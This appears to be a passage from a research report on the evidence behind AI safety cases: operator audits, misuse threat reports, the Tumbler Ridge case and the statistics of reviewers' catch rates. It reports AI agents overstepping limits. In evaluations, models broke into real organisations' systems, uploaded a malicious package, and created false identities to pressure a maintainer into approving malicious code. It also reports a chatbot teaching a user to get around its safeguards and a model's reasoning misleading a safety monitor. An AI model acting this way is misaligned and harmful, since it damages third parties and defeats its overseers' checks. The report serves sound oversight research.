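In a rare figure from an operator's own use, the payroll company Gusto reports that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May have included an action that the automated check refused. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful without slowing people down. The figure shows that the check was running, which a contract could not show, but it doesn't show how many of the refused actions were dangerous or how many dangerous actions the check allowed.

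Auditors could visit randomly chosen operators, compare their settings and review logs with what the safety case assumes, and watch reviewers at work. If they visited 59 operators and found every check in place, the developer could claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of operators have them all in place (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). An audit that found one failure would need to cover 93 operators to support the same claim.

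That claim would give a small firm the same weight as a large one that might run a thousand times as many agents. Choosing operators in proportion to their use would give a better estimate of how much of the model's activity is supervised. Auditors would also have to give little notice, because an operator with a month to prepare could switch its prompts back on.

Customers of cloud companies would be the hardest to include in audits, since the developer may not know who they are. For its other customers, the developer would need a contract that lets auditors in. It could add such a clause to its terms now, starting with the operators that have access to its least protected models.

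## Incident and threat reports: misuse and the people who review it

Audits could show a developer whether operators keep their checks in place, but not who is trying to misuse the model. Most of the public evidence about such attempts comes from threat reports, in which a developer describes misuse that it found and stopped. Incident reports describe something that went wrong, including mistakes by the people running a system. Both cover real attackers and reviewers, whom the experiments could only imitate. But the reports describe individual cases, and most claims in a safety case need a rate.

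### How a case reaches a report

OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* describes how automated systems search for suspicious content, for example with classifiers or by matching files against known illegal material. Users and outsiders can also submit complaints, and staff review some of the cases. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI needs human reviewers because an automated system may detect a worrying signal without capturing what the user meant.

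A reviewer can dismiss the flag, send the case for closer review, or find a violation serious enough for a ban. After a ban, OpenAI may also close the person's other accounts, and the person can appeal. If the reviewers see an imminent and credible risk to others, the company tells the police. Investigators later write up some of the closed cases in a threat report.

Misuse cases are lost at detection, review and reporting. Suppose 10,000 accounts attempt serious misuse in a year, automated systems flag 60% of them, and reviewers recognise 80% of the flagged ones. The developer bans 4,800 accounts and describes a dozen in its report. A safety case needs the detection and recognition rates, but nobody can calculate either from the dozen published cases.

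### Who misuses the models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involve hacking, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation (training one model on another's output). Those responsible include suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and individuals with political motives.

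OpenAI's February report describes similar actors. According to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026), the company banned accounts linked to Chinese law enforcement, romance scammers and influence operations, one of which tried to smear Japan's first woman prime minister. Some users posed as law firms or US officials. Claims Journal (2026) reports that a small set of accounts, probably in China, asked for information about people in the United States and the locations of federal buildings.

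Anthropic and OpenAI describe AI's effect on attackers differently. Anthropic thinks AI has closed much of the gap between state-sponsored hackers and individuals. It describes a lone activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns against multiple victims that would have taken many skilled people a year earlier. In one criminal case, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting the data of about 200 customers of a software company. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's view that most bad actors use AI to speed up old methods and gain few new abilities. Both could be right, because one person using old methods much faster can do what used to need a team.

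Neither company can measure uplift this way. Anthropic judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but has no control group. The misuse calculation by Clymer and colleagues considers only novices with less than $30,000, and the cases show that this would leave out many of the people who attack computer systems.

Some attackers also use other customers' accounts. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a key (the code that lets a company's software use an AI service) and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Checks on the customer's identity don't help against this, because the account belongs to a legitimate customer. The operator branch of the claim tree would need a claim about how quickly operators notice that their keys have been stolen.

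Anthropic found no misuse of its Mythos-class or Fable models apart from one distillation case. The extra safeguards on those models may have worked, fewer attackers may have tried to misuse the models, or the attackers who did may have been better at hiding. The evidence in the report is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### What the counts measure

Developers also publish some totals. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 650 reviewers working eight hours every day, so automated systems presumably decide most of these cases. A claim about human reviewers would then cover only the minority of cases they see.

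The total is also a poor guide to the number of people attempting serious misuse. Anthropic can ban an account for breaking its terms of service or for use from an unsupported country, and one person can open hundreds of accounts. If the total doubled in the next six months, the cause might be more misuse, better detection or a single operation that registered accounts in bulk.

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the same six months. US law requires online services to report child exploitation material when they find it. The page also counts 28 emergency requests for user data, but these came from governments, so they don't measure how often OpenAI approached the police.

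### The Tumbler Ridge account

In February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two relatives at home and six people at a secondary school, then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system detected the shooter's account in June 2025 and that staff reviewed it for violations of the usage policy and for possible referral to the police. According to the letter, they banned the account but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the user had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed the messages, which some of them saw as red flags. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted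 about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the Canadian police confirmed hearing from OpenAI after the attack.

Who made the decision is disputed. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints by people who were at the school. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat and recommended telling the police, but that the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of that team took part or that public relations played any role. British Columbia has also sued, and *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) notes that no court has tested the allegations.

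The two versions call for different repairs. If the reviewers misjudged the messages, they need better criteria or training. If managers overruled them, the reviewers did their job, and the safety case was wrong to claim that someone with authority would act on an alarm. A developer can tell these failures apart afterwards only if it records each reviewer's recommendation separately from the final decision.

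According to O'Leary's letter, OpenAI has made its criteria for telling the police more flexible, because a person who plans violence may never mention a target, a weapon or a date to the chatbot. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases, and the company promised Canadian police a direct contact. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would have referred the June account under the new criteria. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April, as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

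OpenAI would now refer this account, but that is weak evidence for the new criteria, since everybody knows how the case ended. Looser criteria can also lead to many more mistaken reports. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 flagged accounts a year that mention violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. A strict rule might refer 50 accounts and include two of the five, while a looser one might refer 1,000 and include four. The police would receive 996 reports about people who were never going to attack, up from 48, and would probably give each report less attention. OpenAI could test its rule by mixing old conversations from known attackers with many harmless ones, as Evans and colleagues did with old mammograms, and giving them to reviewers who don't know the outcomes.

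According to the letter, OpenAI worked with outside experts on the criteria "several months" before late February, so at least some of the change probably predates the shooting. The letter does not mention rechecking accounts that staff had already banned under the old rule. Whenever a developer loosens its criteria, it could recheck its recent bans against the new ones, which would take much less work than the original review.

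The ban achieved little because the attacker opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting people who return after a ban, but it found the new account only after the attacker's name became public. Clymer and colleagues treat bans as a burden on the attacker, but here OpenAI also lost information, because its staff had identified a worrying user and then lost track of her.

Much of what the public knows about the conversations did not come from OpenAI. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that the company had refused to give the province the chat history. Later that week, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) described the findings of an American journalist who had obtained some of the chats, including that the chatbot taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards. *Report alleges ChatGPT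 gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a later media report, from November, alleging that ChatGPT gave advice about weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies. O'Leary's letter explains how OpenAI handled the accounts but not how the chatbot answered. If the media reports are right, the model's refusals also failed, and someone who read only the letter would have looked for the fault only among the reviewers.

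### A test that reached the real internet

People who run a system can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures its hacking ability with exercises where the model must break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic runs these tests without its usual filters against hacking, which is safe only if the model can't reach any real computers.

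Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses that Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The firm Irregular had built the test environments, and a misunderstanding between the two companies left the environments connected to the internet. Claude had been told that it had no internet access. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic first managed to contact had noticed the intrusion.

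This is the gap between modules that Kelly warned about. Each company's part of the work may have looked sound, but nobody had the job of checking the connection before a test began. Anthropic lists that check among those missing, along with monitoring the tests as they ran and reading the records more thoroughly afterwards. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment.

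After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and identified three incidents within a day of starting. The search missed some runs, and in August staff came across a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records (Anthropic, 2026). An automated first stage picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

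The second search relied on Claude to recognise misbehaviour by Claude, which Anthropic found reason to worry about. It tested whether new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the incidents, and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. The automated check in Claude Code, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three incidents from the July report.

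Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, partly because Claude had repeatedly written that the systems it was attacking were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and were reckless in pursuing the task. It regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. Someone who had based a safety case on the July report would have fixed the network settings and left the module about the model unchanged.

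According to Anthropic's August post, automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false alarms. As a result, the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic does not say how often this happened, but these mistakes show that human review can make an automated check less effective. The company is now making flags harder to dismiss.

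METR is investigating the incidents independently. Its agreement with Anthropic has an initial term of eight weeks, covers records from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information.

### A maintainer who refused

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a case in which a person stopped the harm. The institute was testing seven models on a hacking exercise. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full capabilities. In 10 of 122 runs, agents went beyond the exercise, taking 19 unsanctioned actions in total on the live internet.

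In the most serious sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public open-source project. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes go into the software, to approve the code. The maintainer refused. Separately, a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because of human vigilance, not a reliable technical barrier.

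The agents' activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's own staff discovered it only on the 28th, after a general security alert about unusual network traffic. They stopped everything within an hour, but had no monitoring designed to watch the exercise as it ran.

The maintainer's refusal is one success in one attempt, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a catch rate as low as 5%. The maintainer also had no connection with the test, so neither AISI nor the model's developer could have counted on the maintainer's skill or attention. However, the maintainer was being urged to accept the change, a difficulty that most of the planted-error experiments left out. A developer whose agents propose changes to other people's software would need experiments that include this kind of pressure.

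One of Anthropic's incidents suggests what can happen without such a person. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public registry from which programmers install software. No maintainer had to approve it, and 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before the registry's automated security removed it. The same model took 17 of the 19 actions in the AISI test. The approval step is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference in outcome, but the two attempts were different enough that it may not explain all of it.

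Unlike threat reports, AISI's report also has a known total number of runs. Because AISI had records of every run, it could look for attempts that nobody outside had noticed. All but one of the 10 runs apparently involved Mythos 5, which would be 9 of its 43 runs, compared with 1 of 35 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the filters were off and faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to think the exercise had no permitted solution. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are not independent events.

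### Misuse that nobody detects

No threat report can include an operation that the developer missed. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' traffic for eleven months, so they could hardly have alerted investigators to an attempt in that traffic. The attackers who appear in the reports may also be the careless ones. Some of the criminals in Anthropic's September report left passwords and addresses exposed, and a developer that designs its safeguards around such cases would be preparing for weaker attackers.

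Developers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. This is a sensible way to warn others about new threats, but readers can't tell from the published cases which kinds of misuse are most common. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that only people who make money from these safety systems are examining them. Marple wants an independent authority and thinks companies should have to report violent threats.

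Even so, a single published case can refute a claim in a safety case and require a change to it, such as the claim that nobody without specialist training can run a large hacking campaign with the model's help. A year without a published case wouldn't confirm the claim, because it might mean only that nobody looked in the right place.

Reading a random sample of conversations would avoid relying on filters to choose which ones get reviewed, but serious misuse is rare. If it occurs in one conversation in a million, a developer would have to examine about three million to have a 95% chance of finding one case. Only a model could read that many, and it might miss the same misuse that the filters miss. Having staff break the rules on purpose from test accounts takes less work, but it tests only the kinds of misuse they think of.

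Developers could also estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing two ways of finding it, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging some and counting how many tagged ones turn up in a second catch. Suppose automated systems find 200 abusive accounts and complaints from victims and outsiders identify 100, of which 40 are on both lists. The automated systems then caught 40% of the accounts identified by complaints. If they caught the same share of all abusive accounts, there were about 500, and 240 of them are on neither list. The estimate assumes that the two methods are independent. Careful attackers probably escape both, so the true number would be higher, but the developer could still put the estimate in its safety case as a minimum.

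## How far the studies support the claims

The estimate of undetected misuse at the end of the last section assumes that two ways of detecting misuse are independent. A developer makes the same assumption when it claims that an automated check and a human reviewer together protect better than either alone. Anthropic published enough counts from its study of paid testers to check that assumption.

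### Two barriers that miss the same commands

The testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, with a standard error of about 1.06 percentage points (√(0.136 × 0.864 / 1,053)). The 95% confidence interval is about 11.5% to 15.7% using 1.96 standard errors either way, or 11.6% to 15.8% using Wilson's method, which is a little more accurate. A safety case that treats people like these testers as a barrier should use the lower end of the interval.

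The automated check judged the same commands, so Anthropic's counts also show where the two barriers overlapped.

| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the barriers were independent, testers would have stopped about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They stopped six (about 5%). Both barriers missed 110 commands, compared with about 100 expected if the barriers were independent (116 × 910 / 1,053). A difference this large would occur by chance less than once in 100 studies.

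Adding a tester to the check would therefore have cut the number of missed commands by 5%, from 116 to 110, rather than the 14% expected if their misses were independent. The error is small in absolute terms only because the testers stopped so few commands. If better reviewers stopped 90% of all dangerous commands but only 60% of those that the check allows, multiplying the overall miss rates (11% × 10%) would suggest that 1.1% of commands get past both barriers. The true figure would be 4.4% (11% × 40%).

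Fatigue can't explain the overlap, because the check's catch rate did not fall as sessions got longer. Some commands are probably harder for both people and software to recognise as dangerous. Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it showed the same few dozen to many testers, the 1,053 results are not fully independent and the intervals above are too narrow.

The order of the barriers matters too. In Claude Code's automated mode, people aren't asked about commands that the check allows, so they have no chance to catch the 116 it let through. They are instead asked to decide after the check has blocked several actions. If they could overrule every block, and decided as the testers did, only 137 of the 1,053 commands would stay blocked, slightly fewer than testers stopped on their own. That is a worst case, because the agent often finds another route and a person who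 knows about the block may look more carefully. A safety case that claims layered protection should therefore specify whether the second barrier can overrule the first, and use the second barrier's catch rate on the items that reach it.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in success rate between novices with AI models and novices without them. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, but the data are also compatible with a ratio as high as 2.62.

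In the invented example from the misuse calculation, novices without an assistant caused eight expected deaths a year. Suppose an assistant multiplied every novice's chance of success by the same ratio.

| Ratio | Source of the ratio | Change in expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.79 | Result observed in the trial | 1.7 fewer |
| 1.42 | Later estimate from all five tasks together | 3.4 more |
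| 2.62 | Upper end of the trial's interval | 13 more |

If the developer had declared five extra deaths a year tolerable, the first two ratios would pass and the third would fail. A developer that took "no significant difference" to mean "no uplift" and entered zero would also pass, even though the trial cannot rule out an uplift high enough to fail. Since the developer has to show that the system is safe, it should enter the highest uplift consistent with the evidence.

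Requiring developers to report the upper end of the interval also removes an incentive to run small trials. Small trials rarely show significant differences, which helps a developer that only has to report the absence of one. But they also have wide intervals, so a developer that has to report the upper end is better off running a large trial.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes 33 guidelines for trials like this one and sets a strict significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims. The threshold suits a researcher who claims to have found an effect, but it makes it easier for a developer to wrongly conclude that there is no effect. For a developer that wants to make that claim, the guidelines' advice to report effect sizes with confidence intervals is more useful.

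The developer should also choose its bound before seeing the results. Hong and colleagues' later analysis estimates a ratio of 1.32 for completing the central tasks, with an upper end of 2.35. That upper end is more reassuring than 2.62, but the researchers designed the analysis after learning how few participants had succeeded.

A tighter bound requires a much larger trial or an easier task. If 6.6% of people succeeded in each group, a trial would need about 660 people per group to bring the upper end down to 1.5. If 30% succeeded, about 110 per group would be enough. But an easier task is less like the real one, so the gain in precision is partly offset by a loss of relevance.

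### How many tests a rare failure needs

Some claims allow almost no failures, and the best result a test can give is none at all. If each item fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n items is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

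p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n trials can claim a failure rate below about 3/n, but no lower. The earlier figures of 299 planted errors and 59 audited operators are both applications of this rule.

Showing a miss rate below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 planted errors if reviewers miss none, about 4,700 if they miss one, and about 6,300 if they miss two. The payments firm reviews 2,000 changes a week, so planting an error in every hundredth change gives 20 errors a week. With no misses, the firm could support a miss rate below 1% in 15 weeks, but a rate below 0.1% would take nearly three years. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, put the time before a new model family replaces an old one at six to nine months. At that pace, the firm would have replaced its agent several times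 before the longer test ended.

Ten similar firms could finish the test in 15 weeks by pooling their results, but the result would be an average across ten workplaces. The rule also works only if the errors are independent tests, which they are not if a few people review them all. Suppose one reviewer in 20 misses 10% of dangerous changes and the others miss none. The true miss rate is 0.5%, five times the limit. If 30 reviewers each check 100 planted errors, there is a 21% chance that none of the 30 is careless and the group gets a perfect score. The test is supposed to keep the chance of passing a group with a miss rate over the limit below 5%.

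Confidence in the whole case also falls as the number of claims grows. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) found that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case required about 99.3% in each part. If a developer had 95% confidence in each of the claim tree's 12 lowest-level claims, and its doubts about them were independent, it would have only 54% confidence that all 12 hold (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). To reach 95% overall, it would need about 99.6% in each. At that level, the test for a miss rate of one in 1,000 takes about 5,500 planted errors instead of 3,000.

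This simplifies by treating statistical confidence as a degree of belief, and it assumes that the whole argument fails if any claim does. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that several different arguments for the same claim might ease the demand. That would help only if the arguments can fail separately, which needs checking, as the overlap between testers and the automated check shows.

### From the study to the deployment

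None of these intervals covers uncertainty about whether a result transfers to the people, tasks and model in deployment. *Principles and Guidelines* advises treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI's effects in general. The configurations in these studies can differ from deployment in population, task, people's motivation, duration and model version.

Attackers don't volunteer for trials, so researchers need stand-ins. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies and learned that researchers use students and professionals. One who studied legal work recruited law students because lawyers were too expensive. An interviewee at an AI company expected complete newcomers to gain little from a model but to gain more after six months of learning to use it. A trial that recruits newcomers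 can therefore become out of date even if the model never changes. Reviewers are easier to study because developers can test the people who will do the work.

The task in a trial is usually narrower than the real one. Hong and colleagues simplified some of the work and let people attempt most of the tasks separately. They warn that the results do not show whether a novice could set up a laboratory or complete a whole project. An attacker would have to do both, which makes the real task harder, but a model might also help with the steps the trial left out. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule it out on others. Unlike trial participants, attackers can also choose the route on which the model helps them most.

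Weak motivation probably makes a measured catch rate too low, which is the safer mistake, but it also makes uplift look smaller than it would be for a determined attacker. People know whether they are using an AI model, so some of the measured effect may come from what they expect it to do. Paskov and colleagues leave open whether to remove the effect of these expectations or treat it as part of realistic use. A misuse claim should probably include it, since a person who expects help may be more willing to start.

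Most of the experiments were short, many of them a single session. Practice may improve reviewers' performance and boredom may reduce it, and nobody knows which effect would be larger after six months of reviewing the same agent. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments in which people use an algorithm repeatedly.

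The most obvious difference is the model version. The models changed even during Hong and colleagues' mid-2025 trial, as participants gained access to GPT-5 six weeks in and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By December 2026, the models they used for most of the trial were about a year and a half old, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with newer ones.

The indirect evidence suggests the gap is large. Anthropic's small exercises with Mythos 5 in June 2026 found moderate to high uplift at most stages of a planned attack. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tested nine models on 149 changes that scientists had made to real laboratory protocols. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2% and the others between 34.1% and 47.1%. The test involved no people, and Bean and colleagues found that a model's own scores poorly predicted how well people did with it. A developer can't convert either result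 into a new risk ratio, but it has good reason not to use 2.62 as the upper bound for a model released in 2026.

Results from older models can overstate or understate the risks of a better one. A better model probably gives fewer wrong answers, so an old error rate would overstate the problem. But it may also help attackers more, and rarer errors are harder for reviewers to catch, so old uplift trials and old catch rates are likely to understate the risk.

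### Human studies that keep pace with the models

Trials of outdated models are a familiar problem in medicine. Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined 11,628 papers on language models in healthcare and found that the median randomised trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier. The median for preprints (papers posted before peer review) was three months. Half of the randomised trials gave too little detail to identify the model version tested.

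Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the delay mainly to the choice of model rather than the time trials take. In 62% of the randomised trials, the model belonged to a family that its developer had stopped updating. Among studies of models still under development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs, although there were only 22 such trials. The researchers suggest choosing the newest model when registering a trial and allowing for changes, or designing the trial so that the model can be replaced.

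A safety-case trial in which the model can be replaced would be rerun with each major release, using the same tasks, scoring and recruitment rules but a new control group. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that the same people would perform differently six months later because they would be more used to AI, and the other tools available to them would have improved.

Some results may still hold after the model changes. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes quick randomised trials inside a school tutoring product. It distinguishes the interface and model, which change fast, from the kind of help a product gives, which changes more slowly. The finding that people stop reading permission prompts may likewise hold for years, because it is mostly about people. The share of an agent's errors that people catch will probably change sooner, because each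 version makes different errors.

Paskov and colleagues' interviewees proposed several ways to make human studies cheaper or more reliable. Developers could guarantee researchers a fixed version of a model for the length of a study, and research groups could share a library of tasks. Researchers could also pilot a study with AI agents as participants, which might have revealed the missing instruction that spoiled one of the tasks used by Zhang and colleagues. Agents would be less useful for predicting how hard people would find a task, which was the main problem in Hong and colleagues' trial.

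One interviewee saw phased releases as an unused opportunity, since companies often give a feature to some customers before others anyway. Anthropic's staged switch to automated approval was one such opportunity.

Until repeated trials are common, developers have to decide which old results they can still use. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, recommends separating what a study measured in the past from claims about the present, and updating only the claims that depend on the newest models. Two items in the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues would help. Developers should say which results would prove their conclusion wrong, and predict how the model's abilities will change in the near future. If a developer predicted moderate uplift for its next model, a repeat trial could check that prediction.

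### Where the evidence conflicts

Novices gained a lot in the large on-screen biology trial but not significantly in the large laboratory trial, yet the two results overlap. Converted to a ratio of success rates, the lower end of Zhang and colleagues' on-screen interval is roughly 2.4, below the upper end of Hong and colleagues' laboratory interval, so an uplift of 2.5 would be compatible with both. The trials measured different work, so there is no reason to expect the same uplift in both, but a developer can't cite the laboratory trial as proof that the larger gain doesn't carry over to laboratory work.

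The evidence about who makes decisions conflicts more seriously. In Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of the planning decisions. In the trial by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent's randomly assigned preference shifted analysts' choices of method by 72 percentage points. Both findings can be true because a model that reads a transcript can identify who announced a decision but not where the idea came from, so it would probably have credited many of the analysts with choices that the agent had suggested. The trial is better evidence for judging whether people remain an independent check because it measured influence directly, while the usage data are better evidence of how much people do across ordinary work.

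Catch rates vary the most, from 13.6% of dangerous commands for the testers to 70% of cancers for Evans and colleagues' radiologists in their daily work. A developer could find a published study to support almost any number it wanted. The differences plausibly come from factors such as how rare the errors were and how easy they were to see, but no experiment has varied these factors within one group of people who supervise an agent. A developer can defend a catch rate only by measuring it for the task in the claim or, until then, by using the lowest figure from a comparable task.

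### Claims that nobody has tested

No published trial appears to have measured how well reviewers catch a dangerous action while the agent argues that it is safe. The closest evidence comes from three other situations. In the study by Herdagdelen and colleagues, the agent argued honestly and both options were defensible. The AI advisers with a hidden aim steered members of the public rather than trained reviewers. The maintainer who refused malicious code under pressure from an agent is a single case. Anthropic hid the agent's explanations from its automated check because of the danger that they would sway it, but a human reviewer usually sees them.

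The trial would not be difficult to run. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI in hiring, recommends comparing people working alone, people shown an AI's verdict, people shown the verdict with evidence, and a system that passes on cases or asks for information. For coding agents, a developer could show each tester one dangerous command with no explanation, with a plain description, or with the agent's best case for approving it. If testers caught 50% of the commands when given a plain description, groups of about 390 testers would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. Three groups would take about 1,170 testers, slightly more than Anthropic hired.

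Performance over months is also untested. OpenAI and MIT's trial of chatbot users lasted four weeks and measured loneliness and dependence, not whether people accepted wrong answers. Evans and colleagues planted test mammograms in radiologists' ordinary work for nine months, which shows that hospitals can do this, but the radiologists were not checking an AI system. No one has published how often people approve an action after an automated check has blocked it.

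The table below compares the claims in the claim tree with the evidence for them. Only claims 1.1, 1.2 and 2.2 have an experiment that measured something close to the rate in the claim, and none of those experiments used the combination of people, task and model that a deployment today would involve. For claims 2.3, 3.2 and 4.3, the best evidence is an incident in which something went wrong.

| Claim | Best evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
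|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Users accept few wrong answers on serious tasks | Schlicker and colleagues' heart sound trial | Physicians accepted 42% of the recommendations when all were wrong | The rate for the developer's own product, with errors as rare as in real use |
| 1.2 Users act on correct warnings | Bean and colleagues' trial of medical chatbots | In about three conversations in ten, people left out a relevant condition that the model had named | A trial of warnings with a current model |
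| 1.3 Both rates last for months, and for people working alone | None that measures it | Nothing | A reliance trial that lasts months |
| 2.1 Dangerous actions reach a reviewer in time | Anthropic's records of permission settings | 62% of users have bypassed prompts or told the agent to stop asking about some commands | The share of dangerous actions that a person sees first |
| 2.2 Reviewers stop a stated share at real volume and speed | Anthropic's tester study | A catch rate of 11.6% to 15.8% for obvious dangers in a test setting | Rare errors planted in reviewers' own work, and agents that argue for approval |
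| 2.3 Someone with authority acts on an alarm | The dispute over OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account | An alarm can fail to reach the police | Records of each recommendation and decision, and timed rehearsals |
| 3.1 Operators keep the checks switched on | Administrator settings | How sessions start | Audits of randomly chosen operators |
| 3.2 Only vetted people use less protected versions | Anthropic's unfiltered contractor traffic | About 50,000 people had access that the company's count left out | A test with false applications |
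| 3.3 Operators report failures in time | None that measures it | Nothing beyond a legal duty for some systems | Reporting times for known failures |
| 4.1 Serious attempts are few and attackers give up as estimated | Threat reports | Some kinds of attacker exist | Any rate, and any measure of patience other than expert opinion |
| 4.2 Evading safeguards costs attackers as much time as testers | Clymer and colleagues' method | How to measure the testers' time | A comparison of testers with real attackers |
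| 4.3 Staff fix new weaknesses before risk grows too high | The eleven months of unfiltered contractor traffic | A gap can last far longer than the month that Clymer and colleagues assume | Detection times and timed rehearsals |
| Uplift estimate behind the misuse branch | Hong and colleagues in the laboratory, Zhang and colleagues on a screen | An upper bound of 2.62 for laboratory work with mid-2025 models | A repeat with current models and enough participants for a tighter bound |
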